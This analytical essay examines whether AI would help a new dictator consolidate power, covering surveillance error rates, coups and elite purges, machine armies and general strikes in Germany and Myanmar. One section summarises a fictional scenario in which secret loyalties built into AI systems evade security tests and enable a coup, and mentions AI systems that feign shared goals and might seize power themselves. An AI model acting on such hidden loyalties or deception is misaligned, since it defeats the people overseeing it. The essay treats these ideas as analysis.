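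Both schemes repeated the same arithmetical error. A faulty rule misjudges everyone it fits, whereas a clerk's mistake affects one case. Because the error is the same each time, it is also easy to correct once somebody in charge wants to know about it. In Australia, senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful and went ahead anyway, and a dictator's officials would have more reason to keep quiet about such faults.

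A 2025 case shows how quickly a government can now act on such a list. That spring, a small team of American officials ran the names of 1.3 million foreign students through a national crime database and got about 6,400 matches, as an official later told a federal court. The government cancelled thousands of students' immigration records, including those of some students whose charges had been dismissed or who had committed only traffic offences. It restored the records within weeks, after more than a hundred lawsuits, but a ruler who controlled the courts could have left them cancelled.

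These victims sued, complained to journalists and voted rather than taking up arms. In the Netherlands, the cabinet resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Wrongly accused people who have no court or newspaper to turn to may give up or look for other ways to fight back.

### When innocence no longer protects

The standard account of why they might fight is *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas. He argues that violence deters people only if they can avoid it by behaving in a certain way. If soldiers kill only villagers who help the guerrillas, a farmer can protect himself by refusing to help. But if the soldiers burn the whole village after every ambush, he loses his house whether he helped or not. Under such indiscriminate repression, which punishes people whether or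 not they opposed the regime, obedience no longer keeps him safe, while joining the guerrillas at least gets him a rifle and some protection.

In the example country, however, this reasoning mostly favours the ruler. Although 92% of the people on the list are innocent, a person deciding whether to join the opposition cares about his own chance of being flagged, which is 1% if he stays out of trouble and 90% if he doesn't. A system can therefore flag mostly innocent people and still give the population a strong reason to obey.

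The gap between 1% and 90% could seem narrower to people who don't know the error rate and have to guess it from the arrests they hear about. If the mistakes fall at random, somebody who knows 150 people has a 78% chance (1 − 0.99^150) of knowing at least one innocent person on the list. If he concludes that the police take anybody, he may act as though obeying won't protect him.

He could also decide to be more careful than ever. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst quoted by ICIJ, regards the apparent randomness in Xinjiang as deliberate, because people who don't know when they are in danger stay afraid. Such randomness would work only as long as people believe that extra caution helps.

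The errors could instead fall mostly on one group. If all 999,000 false positives belonged to a minority of two million, an innocent member would have an even chance of being flagged, and keeping quiet would protect him much less. Errors do tend to cluster. Sania and colleagues report that a welfare fraud model tested by Amsterdam wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, and the city abandoned it. According to ICIJ, police in some Xinjiang villages had orders to round up nearly 40% of the adults. Kalyvas's argument applies much better to those villages than to a country where the mistakes are spread thinly.

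### Bombed and shelled villages

Testing whether indiscriminate violence creates opponents is hard because governments use it where they already have enemies. A bombed village that later supports the rebels may have supported them all along. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found a way around this problem in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), a study of the Vietnam War that involves an early targeting algorithm.

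American advisers answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each South Vietnamese hamlet. A computer combined the answers into a score and rounded it to one of five grades, and planners saw only the grade. Two nearly identical hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 therefore got different grades, and the one with the worse grade was bombed more. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below these thresholds with hamlets just above them. They found that going from no bombing to the average amount raised the probability of a communist guerrilla squad operating nearby by about 27 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 38% across all hamlets. Bombing also made attacks on officials, troops and civilians more likely and weakened local government.

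Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas had reached a similar conclusion in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), finding that bombing moved control of hamlets towards the communists. They followed who controlled each hamlet in the months after bombing in 1969 and used several statistical methods, including matching bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones. Their design relies more on having measured every relevant difference between hamlets than the study using rounding thresholds does, but the two studies support each other.

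Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) found the opposite in Chechnya, using Russian artillery fire on villages between 2000 and 2005. Russian gunners often fired at unpredictable times and places, partly because of doctrine and sometimes because they were drunk, so Lyall argued that the choice of village was close to random. He paired 159 cases of shelling with similar villages that weren't shelled and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after. Attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Heavier or deadlier shelling didn't provoke more attacks either.

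These results can all be true. In Vietnam, the communists could offer villagers protection and an alternative government, while the Chechen insurgents were fewer and were losing. Kalyvas himself expected indiscriminate violence to work when one side is far stronger. The studies also measured different things. Lyall counted attacks over three months, which doesn't measure whether villagers hated the Russians more than before, because angry villagers don't attack if they are afraid or have fled.

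Gaza fits the Vietnamese pattern better, as far as anyone can tell. In January 2025, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. That was an intelligence estimate, and we can't use it to separate the effect of wrongly chosen targets from that of the war as a whole.

### From villages to a surveilled state

A new dictator who controls the whole country is probably in a position more like that of the Russians in Chechnya than the Americans in Vietnam. His opponents hold no territory that frightened citizens could flee to. He also arrests individuals rather than shelling whole areas, and prisoners can't join a rebellion. The wartime evidence therefore probably overstates how much open resistance his mistakes would cause.

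The Soviet Union is an example of a regime that survived arresting innocent people on a large scale. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's secret police worked to regional arrest quotas, relied heavily on confessions under torture, and arrested about 1.6 million people, of whom they shot about 680,000. Those arrested made up around 1% of the population, nearly the same share as in the example country, and the great majority had done nothing against the regime. No uprising followed, and Stalin ruled until he died in 1953. However, he had beaten his rivals by 1929 and had spent years building the police force that carried out the arrests. A ruler who tried this in his first months would be taking a much greater risk.

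The risk is greatest among the ruler's own enforcers. The example country has 530,000 soldiers and police. A system that flagged 1% of innocent people at random would flag about 5,300 loyal ones. If each soldier or police officer has ten close relatives, about one in ten, or some 50,000 armed people, would have an innocent relative on the list. In Vietnam and Chechnya, the government had rarely armed the people whose families suffered. The ruler could exempt his forces and their families, but then the system would stop looking for opponents where they are most dangerous. In 2017, officials in Xinjiang complained that flagged public employees and students were "difficult to handle".

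This effect depends on the error rate, and even imperfect software may make fewer errors than the people it replaces. Informers make mistakes and also lie. The sociologist Reinhard Mann studied a sample of files from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, in Düsseldorf and found that 37% of the denunciations arose from private quarrels. An AI system has no such personal motive. But if it learns from old police files, it also learns from the false denunciations in them, and it may repeat them with more authority.

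Better information seems to reduce the backlash. In *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010), Lyall compared sweeps of Chechen villages by Russian troops with sweeps by pro-Russian Chechens, who spoke the language and knew the families. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40% more after the Chechen sweeps. Some of that difference may be because Chechens could make more credible threats against people they knew, rather than because they chose targets more accurately.

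The most relevant evidence on surveillance in peacetime comes from China. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu starts from the idea that a dictator who can't tell his enemies from his friends has to keep everyone content with public services. If surveillance shows him who his enemies are, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this with the Golden Shield, a national programme of digital police surveillance that reached counties at different times. He compared changes in counties that had it with changes over the same period in counties that didn't. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods.

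This is a serious problem for the backlash argument because it suggests that governments use better information to repress more selectively. But it doesn't show how selective they became. Activists are the easiest opponents to identify because they act in public, and Xu's data can't show how many uninvolved people the same police wrongly detained. His comparison controls for constant differences between counties, but counties may have received the system early because their governments were already planning to crack down.

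In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more face recognition technology after protests, and that places that bought more of it later had less unrest. Moscow used the same technology on a small scale. According to Sania and colleagues, by 2022 the metro's face recognition system had identified 141 residents whom police then detained for taking part in protests. Many people who had protested before also reported that police arrested them shortly before public holidays, before any protest had begun.

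The police in Moscow were looking for people who had already protested, which is much easier than predicting who might oppose the government. A ruler who targets only people who have already acted largely avoids the base-rate problem, but he misses every opponent who hasn't yet acted, including any who are planning a coup.

People can stay angry even when unrest falls. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (2019), by Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov, follows Ukrainian communities for eight decades after the famine that Stalin's policies caused there in 1932–34. The communities that had suffered most behaved more loyally than others while Moscow could credibly threaten to punish them, but became more hostile whenever that threat weakened.

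If this pattern holds elsewhere, a new ruler could wrongly target hundreds of thousands of people and see little resistance for years. But if his enforcers wavered, many of those people would act against him at the same time. Accurate targeting would reduce that danger from the start, and the extra month or two needed to check a list seems a short delay by comparison. Xinjiang's quotas and the reported pressure for targets in Gaza suggest that rulers and commanders in a hurry often don't take the time.

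## Whether AI frees a ruler from bargaining with elites

The people best placed to remove a new ruler are usually the ones who helped him into power. Reaching a deal with them (an elite bargain) can take a long time because neither side can be sure the other will keep it. If AI let him do without these allies, it would remove this delay, which faster databases and better cameras hardly shorten. But someone has to run the AI, and he could end up having to keep those people happy instead.

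### Who removes dictators

Of the two dangers a dictator faces, from the masses and from the allies who share power with him, the second has brought down far more rulers. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted the dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish the cause for 303 of the 316:

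| Who or what removed the dictator | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses the word "coup" for all 205 removals by insiders, whether or not soldiers carried them out. They include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

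The count covers only dictators who fell, so it doesn't show that the masses are harmless. Uprisings may be rare because rulers spend so much to prevent them. The two dangers also overlap. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu fell to an uprising in December 1989, but only after the army refused to keep using force against the crowds.

A ruler and his allies find it hard to bargain because nobody can enforce their deals. If the ruler promises a general the defence ministry and then breaks the promise, the general can't take him to court. The general's only real protection is the threat to remove the ruler, and the ruler has a strong reason to weaken that threat. Svolik thinks committees with fixed members and regular meetings can help, because they let allies see whether the ruler is taking more than his share. China's top party bodies began to meet regularly under formal rules only after the reforms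 of the 1980s, more than 30 years after the party took power.

Some rulers have already bargained with elites before they take power. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels last unusually long because the leader had to delegate control to his commanders during the war. After years of fighting together, the commanders have good reason to believe his promises. A ruler who takes power in an overnight coup has no such history.

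### A guard strong enough to be dangerous

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, but if he keeps it weak, the next uprising or invasion may succeed. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this reasoning overlooks that a general who overthrows the ruler also inherits the ruler's enemies. Suppose a coup would succeed three times out of four, and the general would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize whether it worked or not. Staying loyal is worth half the prize. With no other enemy, the coup is worth 0.65 of the prize (0.75 − 0.1), which is more than the 0.5 from loyalty, so he rebels. Now add an enemy that the army has only a one-in-three chance of beating, whoever is in charge. The value of loyalty falls to 0.17 (0.5 ÷ 3) and that of the coup to 0.15 (0.75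 ÷ 3 − 0.1), so he stays loyal.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always give the army just enough resources to keep it loyal, though sometimes too few to win. Coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler arms the general for a big war and the general can see that the enemy is weak, the general has both the means and the motive to rebel. McMahon and Slantchev stress that this is not a general model of coups. It also assumes that the ruler can set the army's budget as he likes, which a ruler in his first month often can't do.

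The "enemy" in this model can be domestic. If AI helps a ruler find and crush the opposition within weeks, it also removes one of the general's reasons for staying loyal. As long as the army is human, better control of the masses can therefore make the ruler's allies more dangerous. But AI could also give the ruler his own estimate of the threat, so that he no longer has to rely on the general's. McMahon and Slantchev's result suggests that this would make coups less likely.

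### What loyalty is worth to a general

An ally's choice can be written as an inequality. He stays loyal if

s ≥ p × V − (1 − p) × L

Here s is the value of the share he expects from the ruler, p is the chance that a plot succeeds, V is the prize if it does, and L is the punishment if it fails.

A general in the example country has a share worth $100 million to him. Ruling in the dictator's place would be worth $500 million, and he regards prison or death as a loss of $200 million. A plot with a 40% chance of success is worth $80 million to him (0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 200), less than his share, so he stays loyal. He would rebel if the chance rose above 43%.

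That calculation assumes that he trusts the ruler to pay. The threshold falls if he expects the ruler to replace him:

| What the general expects if he stays loyal | Value of loyalty | He rebels if a plot's chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| To keep his full share | $100 million | 43% |
| A 60% chance of dismissal with nothing | $40 million | 34% |
| Certain dismissal with nothing | 0 | 29% |
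| Certain prison or death | −$200 million | 0% |

If a coup would have a 40% chance of success, the general in this example is loyal only when he expects to keep most of his share. If he is sure the ruler will imprison or kill him, he should attempt one whatever the odds. A ruler who plans to discard his allies therefore has good reason to hide the plan, or to offer them comfortable exile and pay them as they leave.

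### How quickly rulers have shed allies

Some rulers have removed powerful allies soon after taking power, without AI. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, used news reports to record when 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries dismissed, replaced or demoted rivals in the security forces between 1969 and 2003. Such purges took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Rulers who took power in a coup were most likely to purge at the start, and they purged more than other rulers until about their sixth year. Rulers who took power in other ways purged least at the start.

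Sudduth argues that coup leaders purge early because they are relatively safe then. She found that they were in less danger of a coup than other new dictators until about their third year. Her explanation is that a successful coup shows everyone that enough armed men support the new leader, so potential plotters expect to lose and don't join in. The ruler can use this period to dismiss people he couldn't safely remove later, including some who put him in power. The pattern of early purges remained when she left out purges of officers with ties to the previous government.

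Gaafar Nimeiry, who seized power in Sudan in 1969, dismissed three of the officers who had carried out his coup. One of them organised another coup, which failed when other officers refused to join. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif, who had not come to power in a coup, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours, Musharraf's supporters in the army had occupied the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

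This is good evidence that a ruler can purge quickly, but weaker evidence that purging makes him safe. In Sudduth's data, the coup leaders' risk of being overthrown started low and then rose quickly, even though many of them had purged their forces. Purging the most dangerous allies can also take years. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) finds that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who are more powerful and better connected than those who come later. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, who came to power in the Iraqi coup of 1968, took three years, until late 1971, to force out two of the plot's leading generals, and that was fast by the standards of most dictatorships.

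A failed coup gives a ruler another opportunity to consolidate power, because it shows him who is disloyal and makes everyone else reluctant to try again. Geddes and colleagues score dictators from 0 to 1 on how far they rule alone, using signs such as whether they personally control the security forces and appointments to high office. Between 1946 and 2010, the average score rose by 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when the dictator survived one. For rulers who survived, the typical score, estimated with a statistical model, was about 0.37 just before the attempt and 0.50 two years later. Most of the change was in control of the security forces.

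Iraq's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 within about a year of a failed coup in 1973, as Saddam Hussein, then al-Bakr's deputy, consolidated power. Under Vladimir Putin, who faced no coup attempt in the 2000s, Russia's score took the whole decade to rise from 0.54 to 0.61.

These figures may exaggerate the effect of a failed coup, since rulers who survive one may have been stronger to begin with. They also leave out how long a ruler waits for such an opportunity. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 with a ruling council of twelve officers, and by 1974 he seemed to be losing influence. After some council members joined a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five, and he abolished it in 1977. He had been in power for six years before he got the chance to sideline his colleagues, which then took two more.

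AI could shorten such waits by giving a ruler some of the information that a failed coup provides. It could monitor his allies' calls and meetings and tell him when they were too divided to resist. But a ruler is safer after a failed coup largely because his allies have all seen the plotters lose. A private report on who is disloyal would help him choose whom to arrest, but it wouldn't frighten the others in the same way.

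### Who would control a machine army

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, lists among the dangers of advanced AI that it could give autocrats a military advantage that makes coups less likely. If robots and drones replace soldiers, a colonel no longer has a regiment to bring over to a plot. The ruler then depends on fewer people, but each of them may control far more than a colonel does:

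| Who | What they control | What they could do to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | How the AI models are trained | Build in a hidden loyalty to someone else |
| Holders of credentials | The digital keys that prove an order is genuine | Give orders in his name or lock him out |
| Data-centre managers | The computers that run the models | Cut off any machine that relies on them |
| Update engineers | New software for machines already in service | Change how thousands of machines behave overnight |
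| Factory managers | New robots and spare parts | Hold back deliveries or fit altered parts |

The ordinary staff of the data centres and factories could also stop work, but they would be much less able to take the ruler's place.

A human army gives the ruler some protection that a machine army might lack. Plotters have to approach other officers in secret, and each officer may report them or wait to see who wins. McMahon and Slantchev mention that recruiting officers this way may be so hard in a very large and complicated army that it discourages coups altogether, which could help explain why the Soviet army stayed out of politics. They doubt that this difficulty matters in most countries. Someone who can send orders to every robot doesn't need to persuade fellow officers, so a ruler with a machine army may have fewer potential plotters, each with a better chance of success.

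Suppose that 20 people could each take over the machines alone, and that each has a 1% chance of trying in any given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is 18% a year (1 − 0.99^20). If every important order needs approval from two of them, the chance that two or more turn disloyal in the same year is only 1.7%. That figure holds only if they decide independently, and conspirators don't, but a two-key rule would still help a lot. It would also give the key holders a veto over the ruler. He could keep a master key that overrides theirs, but anyone who stole it or held him at gunpoint would then control the whole army.

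Forethought describes how the builders of such machines could turn on a ruler. In a fictional scenario set in 2030, the American government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a national AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to build a secret loyalty to him into every later generation. Security tests don't find it, because no outside organisation has AI good enough to look for it. The armed forces then adopt the systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

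The scenario is meant to warn democracies, but a dictator could lose power in the same way. To check whether his machines are loyal, he needs someone who understands them, and that may be the person he is worried about. He might also lose power without any human plotting against him. Forethought considers AI systems that only pretend to share their user's goals and might seize power for themselves after helping him take it. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler gives a very able general fewer resources if he doubts the general's loyalty. The same reasoning would apply to an AI commander whose loyalty he can't check, so he would get less use out of it.

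### Whether a few technicians are easier to manage

Anyone who expects AI to make consolidation fast can reply that 20 technicians are much easier to manage than an army. The ruler could assign ten guards to each technician, 200 in all, and have software read everything the technicians write. He could also pay them enormous sums at little cost to the state. Unlike generals, they would have no troops to fight for them if he cancelled their access before arresting them.

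He might then replace most of them too, with AI systems loyal only to him that write the updates, run the data centres and watch for intruders. That would complete the replacement of allies that Forethought warns about. He would no longer need to bargain with elites, which would remove any delay the bargaining causes.

That reply seems right about the long run if the ruler can confirm the AI's loyalty, which he probably can't do himself. Using one AI system to inspect another helps only if the same people haven't corrupted both. He could buy systems from rival companies and have them check each other, much as dictators keep separate security services to watch one another, but this would take longer to set up and give him more companies to watch. Forethought judged in 2025 that AI systems could already learn to hide their intentions, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. It expected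 both hiding and detection to improve, but nobody knows which will improve faster.

The technicians also have bargaining power while the ruler needs them. A deputy can often replace an army chief, but if only a handful of people understand how the machines authenticate orders, the ruler can't arrest them all until someone else has learned the system. At first, he may have to bargain with them as carefully as earlier dictators did with their generals.

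Mistrust persists at the top of states that use a lot of technology. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth, 2026) reports that in January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general. By then Xi Jinping had led the country for over 13 years and had one of the world's largest surveillance systems. The investigation could mean that he still feared his generals. It could also mean that he no longer had to, since Sudduth's earlier work suggests that rulers carry out purges when a coup is unlikely to succeed.

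### Why allies might act early

The ruler faces most of the danger before robots are ready to replace the generals. Generals who expect to be replaced know that their power to remove the ruler will only decline, so if they are going to act, they have reason to do it soon.

This differs from an ordinary purge in Sudduth's model, where the elite compares its chance of removing the ruler now with its chance later. Just after a coup, that chance might be 20%, rising to 40% in a few years as the new leader's show of strength fades. The ruler can then dismiss enough officers to cut the later chance to 20%, and the elite will tolerate this because waiting leaves it no worse off. But if the officers expect automation to cut their later chance to 5%, in the model they attack at once. The ruler could promise to look after them, but nothing would make him keep the promise once he had robots to replace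 them.

In the model, the only punishment for a failed coup is the loss of power, so officers attack even when they will probably fail. With the punishment in the earlier example, a general who is certain of dismissal rebels only if his chance of success is above 29%. At 20% he would do better to retire quietly. So a coup leader who automates his forces in his first two or three years, while his allies still think a plot would fail, may well avoid a revolt.

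Allies may also fail to act together. A ruler can replace them one at a time and let each believe he will be spared. In a large ruling group, everyone can hope somebody else will take the risk of stopping him. A foreign enemy would also help the ruler by giving him an innocent reason to order combat robots. On McMahon and Slantchev's account, it would also give his generals a reason to stay loyal while he does so.

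They could instead demand a share of control over the machines. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. These rules are meant to protect democracy, but a dictator's generals could ask for them to protect themselves. If the generals got these rules, each would control some of the military AI, and the elite bargain would survive automation. But the ruler would have to negotiate the arrangement, and he would have no more reason to keep it than any other promise.

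### How long the dangerous period lasts

The two sides make different assumptions about the transition from human forces to machines. Someone who expects fast consolidation has to assume that the ruler gets reliable machines before his allies stop him, and that the people who run the machines are loyal or too closely watched to rebel. These assumptions are most plausible if he inherits an army that an earlier government already automated. His generals then have few soldiers to rebel with, and he only needs to secure the keys that control the army, which might take days.

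The view that a ruler would still have to bargain with elites assumes that he starts with a mostly human army, and that his allies see its replacement coming while they can still act. Replacing the whole army with robots would take about two years even if all the world's factories worked for him, and nobody could hide an order for a million robots. But he doesn't need to replace the whole army to be safe from a coup.

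Suppose the generals could bring 10,000 soldiers into the capital, and the ruler has 15,000 loyal guards. McMahon and Slantchev use a formula in which each side's chance of winning equals its proportion of the total strength. If the two sides are equally skilled, the generals have a 40% chance. At those odds, the general in the earlier example stays loyal only as long as he expects to keep most of his share. The ruler needs 25,000 guards to reduce the generals' chance to 29%, low enough that even a general who is sure he will be dismissed would not rebel.

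If one robot can replace one soldier, the ruler needs 10,000 robots. The world's humanoid factories could together build that many in about ten weeks at the 2026 rate, or in two to three days at 1.5 million a year. Delivery and training would take more time, and no humanoid on sale in 2026 can fight. But once robots that can fight exist, his allies could have only a few months in which they have both a reason to rebel and a good enough chance of succeeding. They would have to notice the danger and agree on a plan in that time. Musharraf's supporters needed less than a day, though they already knew he had been dismissed as army chief.

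## What essential workers can withhold

Even a ruler with enough loyal guards to deter his generals depends on unarmed workers such as power-line crews, doctors, railway workers and bank clerks. If they refuse to work, a new government may be unable to run trains or pay its soldiers, and it may fall before it has consolidated its rule. Forethought expects strikes to lose this power once AI can do the strikers' work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that states and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed human labour, and that unions lose leverage when employers have an AI alternative. Neither source measures this effect, and both have in mind AI that can do nearly every job. Until AI can do that, a ruler's exposure to strikes depends on which jobs still need people.

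### Where leverage comes from

A group of workers has leverage if its absence does a lot of damage, if the ruler needs a long time to replace it, and if the strikers can hold out. Some stoppages also hurt only after stocks have run out. As a rough formula:

total damage = d × (min(r, h) − b)

Here d is the damage per day, r is the number of days until the ruler has replacements, h is the number of days the strikers can hold out, and b is the number of days before anyone feels the stoppage. If b is longer than the strike, the damage is zero. With invented figures for the example country:

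| Group on strike | Strikers | Damage per day (d) | Days before it hurts (b) | Days to replace them (r) | Days they can hold out (h) | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controllers | 2,000 | $1 billion | 0 | 180 | 20 | $20 billion |
| Fuel tanker drivers | 20,000 | $1 billion | 5 | 30 | 20 | $15 billion |
| Teachers | 1,000,000 | $0.1 billion | 0 | 365 | 60 | $6 billion |
| Chip-plant engineers | 5,000 | $0.5 billion | 365 | 730 | 60 | 0 |

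In this example, each striking grid controller does $10 million of damage and each striking teacher $6,000. The controllers matter so much because nobody else can do their work and almost everyone else's work depends on it. When a few shop assistants strike, their colleagues can serve the customers, but if a control room is empty and the power fails, the shop closes even if all its staff came in.

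Governments can sometimes cope without a group that looked irreplaceable. In August 1981 nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed the roughly 11,000 who ignored his order to return. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike kept most flights going. Rebuilding the workforce took about a decade, but the government could wait because a reduced service was enough in the meantime.

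### Five days in Berlin

The Kapp Putsch of March 1920 shows how quickly workers and officials can stop a new government. To meet the troop limits in the Treaty of Versailles, the German government had ordered some of the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz sent one of these units, a brigade of about 5,000 men, into Berlin on the night of 12 March. The army refused to defend the government, so the president and most of his ministers fled to Dresden and then Stuttgart. The next morning Wolfgang Kapp, an East Prussian official, declared himself chancellor.

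*Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht, 1966) describes the morning of the putsch inside the Chancellery, where Brecht was a senior official. He put the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat because he remembered how bare earlier decrees had looked without one. When one of Kapp's men asked whether he would work for the new chancellor, he answered that he knew only the old one, and left. He had already phoned his brother to warn him that a general strike was coming, and his brother said he would fill the bathtub because he knew from experience that strikes cut off the water.

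Social Democratic leaders called the strike that morning, and the main union federation joined in the afternoon. The strike spread across the country on Monday 15 March and involved 12 million people, according to Schneider (2021), *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*. Trains and trams stopped, nobody delivered the post or connected telephone calls, and factories and government offices closed. Berlin's electricity, gas and water also failed, according to German History in Documents and Images. The Reichsbank, the central bank, refused to pay out the rebel soldiers' wages.

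Kapp offered the unions a share in his government. When their leader, Carl Legien, refused, Kapp decreed that strike leaders and pickets could be shot under martial law. Soldiers fired on strikers in several places, but the strike held, and Kapp gave up on 17 March.

The strike only partly explains the collapse of Kapp's putsch, which Brecht attributes equally to the workers, the loyalty of most top officials, and the shallowness of the venture. In eastern Germany, though, many officials went over to Kapp. A better-prepared usurper who could pay his troops might have outlasted the strike, which had run for only a few days.

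Hitler faced no such strike in 1933. Brecht points out that President Hindenburg had appointed him, so officials had no rival government to obey. Schneider adds that the labour movement was divided, resigned and weakened by mass unemployment. With about six million Germans out of work, strikers would also have been much easier to replace.

Some of the work that people refused to do for Kapp can now be done without them. Telephone exchanges connect calls automatically, and a decree can be drafted by an AI system and published without printers. Whether the central bank could refuse the ruler money would now depend on who holds the credentials to the payment system, and the ruler could perhaps seize those. Water, power and railways still need staff on site.

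### Myanmar after February 2021

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, before the newly elected parliament could meet. Health workers began to strike the next day. Frontier Myanmar's *Teachers, students join anti-coup campaign as hospital staff stop work* reports that employees at nearly 100 government hospitals stopped work in the first days, while most civil servants were still working. Many of those civil servants soon joined what became known as the Civil Disobedience Movement. Most of the participation figures below come from New Mandala's *The Centrality of the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM) in Myanmar’s Post-Coup Era* (2021), and the railway figure comes from an official quoted by The Irrawaddy.

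| Group | Share that joined | When | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civil servants | 41% (over 410,000 of about 1 million) | by August 2021 | The opposition's National Unity Government |
| Railway staff | 99% | February | A railway official |
| Health workers | 90% | first month | Local news outlets |
| University and college staff | 60% | early May | A teachers' federation |
| School teachers | 27% | early May | The same federation |
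| Police | about 1% (880 of 84,000) | early March | Local news outlets |

Most of these figures come from people who wanted the strike to look large, but reports of its effects agree that it was large. The Vibes' *Myanmar’s civil servant strikes start to bite* (2021) describes deserted hospitals, dark government offices and trains that didn't leave their stations. Staff at public and private banks also walked out, and the banking system largely shut down. People moved cash through informal brokers or mobile services that charged up to 10%. AP's *100 days in power, Myanmar junta holds pretense of control* (2021) reports that primary and secondary schooling was also beginning to collapse. About 90% of the nine million pupils didn't enrol for the new school year.

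The junta began by issuing warnings and promoting workers who stayed. It then set deadlines for returning to work and demanded repayment of two months' salary that the previous government had advanced during the pandemic. It evicted about 1,000 railway workers and their families from public housing. By 22 May it had suspended about 145,000 teachers and lecturers, and it charged at least 600 health workers under a law that carries up to three years in prison. Diamond (2021), in *Myanmar*, reports that the internet blackouts the junta imposed on its opponents were hurting businesses already short of staff.

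The junta couldn't replace the doctors. It announced that military doctors and nurses would restore the health service, but according to New Mandala it failed to do this. When a wave of Covid arrived in June, independent media counted at least 600 deaths a day in Yangon alone, twice the official figure for the whole country. Some doctors returned to work because soldiers threatened them, and others because they felt they had to help.

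Money was probably the strikers' greatest weakness. In 2021 two of the main support funds reported helping about 11,500 people in total, and one estimate put just over 5,000 on a third fund's payroll. Together that is roughly 4% of the 410,000 on strike. Paying every striker even the lowest monthly allowance, 50,000 kyat (about A$50), would have cost around A$20 million a month. Independent Research Network's *Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement* (2022), based on more than 40 interviews, found that every striker was struggling to make ends meet. It cites an estimate that over 150,000 had gone back to work by 2022. An opposition official counted about 350,000 still registered as strikers, so the register probably included some who had returned to work.

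The strikers lasted as long as they did partly because the state couldn't keep track of them. There were too many for officials to record, and one university professor received nothing worse than a letter. The army did search for payments to strikers, and many strikers were afraid to touch their own savings. A regime that linked its databases and searched them with AI could find the strikers, their donors and any new employers within days. That would shorten h in the formula without replacing any workers. AI could do this well before robots can do work such as repairing power lines.

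### Slowing a ruler and removing him

Myanmar's army put down the street protests with deadly force, many protesters took up arms, and the country slid into civil war. By March 2026 nearly 93,300 people had died and 3.7 million had fled their homes, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar’s junta chief expected to hand over top military post*. The junta had arrested more than 30,600 people and was still holding about 22,500.

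The coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, is still in charge. The Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar’s parliament elects ruling general as president, keeping the army in charge* (2026) reports that parliament made him president in April 2026, by 429 votes out of 584, after an election from which the junta excluded its main opponents. In July he promised special elections in 2027 for constituencies in 102 townships where fighting had prevented a vote. AP (2026) reports that he also said conscription, which the army began to enforce in 2024, would continue. He admitted that the departure of young people was hurting the economy, though he didn't mention that many of them leave to avoid the draft. Myanmar Now's *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing remains barred from ASEAN summit despite assuming presidency* (2026) reports that in November Southeast Asia's regional bloc still refused to invite him to its summit.

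The strike against Kapp reversed a seizure of power, while the one in Myanmar only slowed consolidation. Nearly six years after the coup, armed groups inside Myanmar still control territory and hope to overthrow the government, so the regime is not consolidated by the definition used here. It is hard to tell how much of this delay the strike caused. Former civil servants run schools and clinics for the opposition, and defectors have trained its fighters, but ethnic armies were fighting the state for decades before 2021. The delay has also harmed the population far more than it has harmed the generals.

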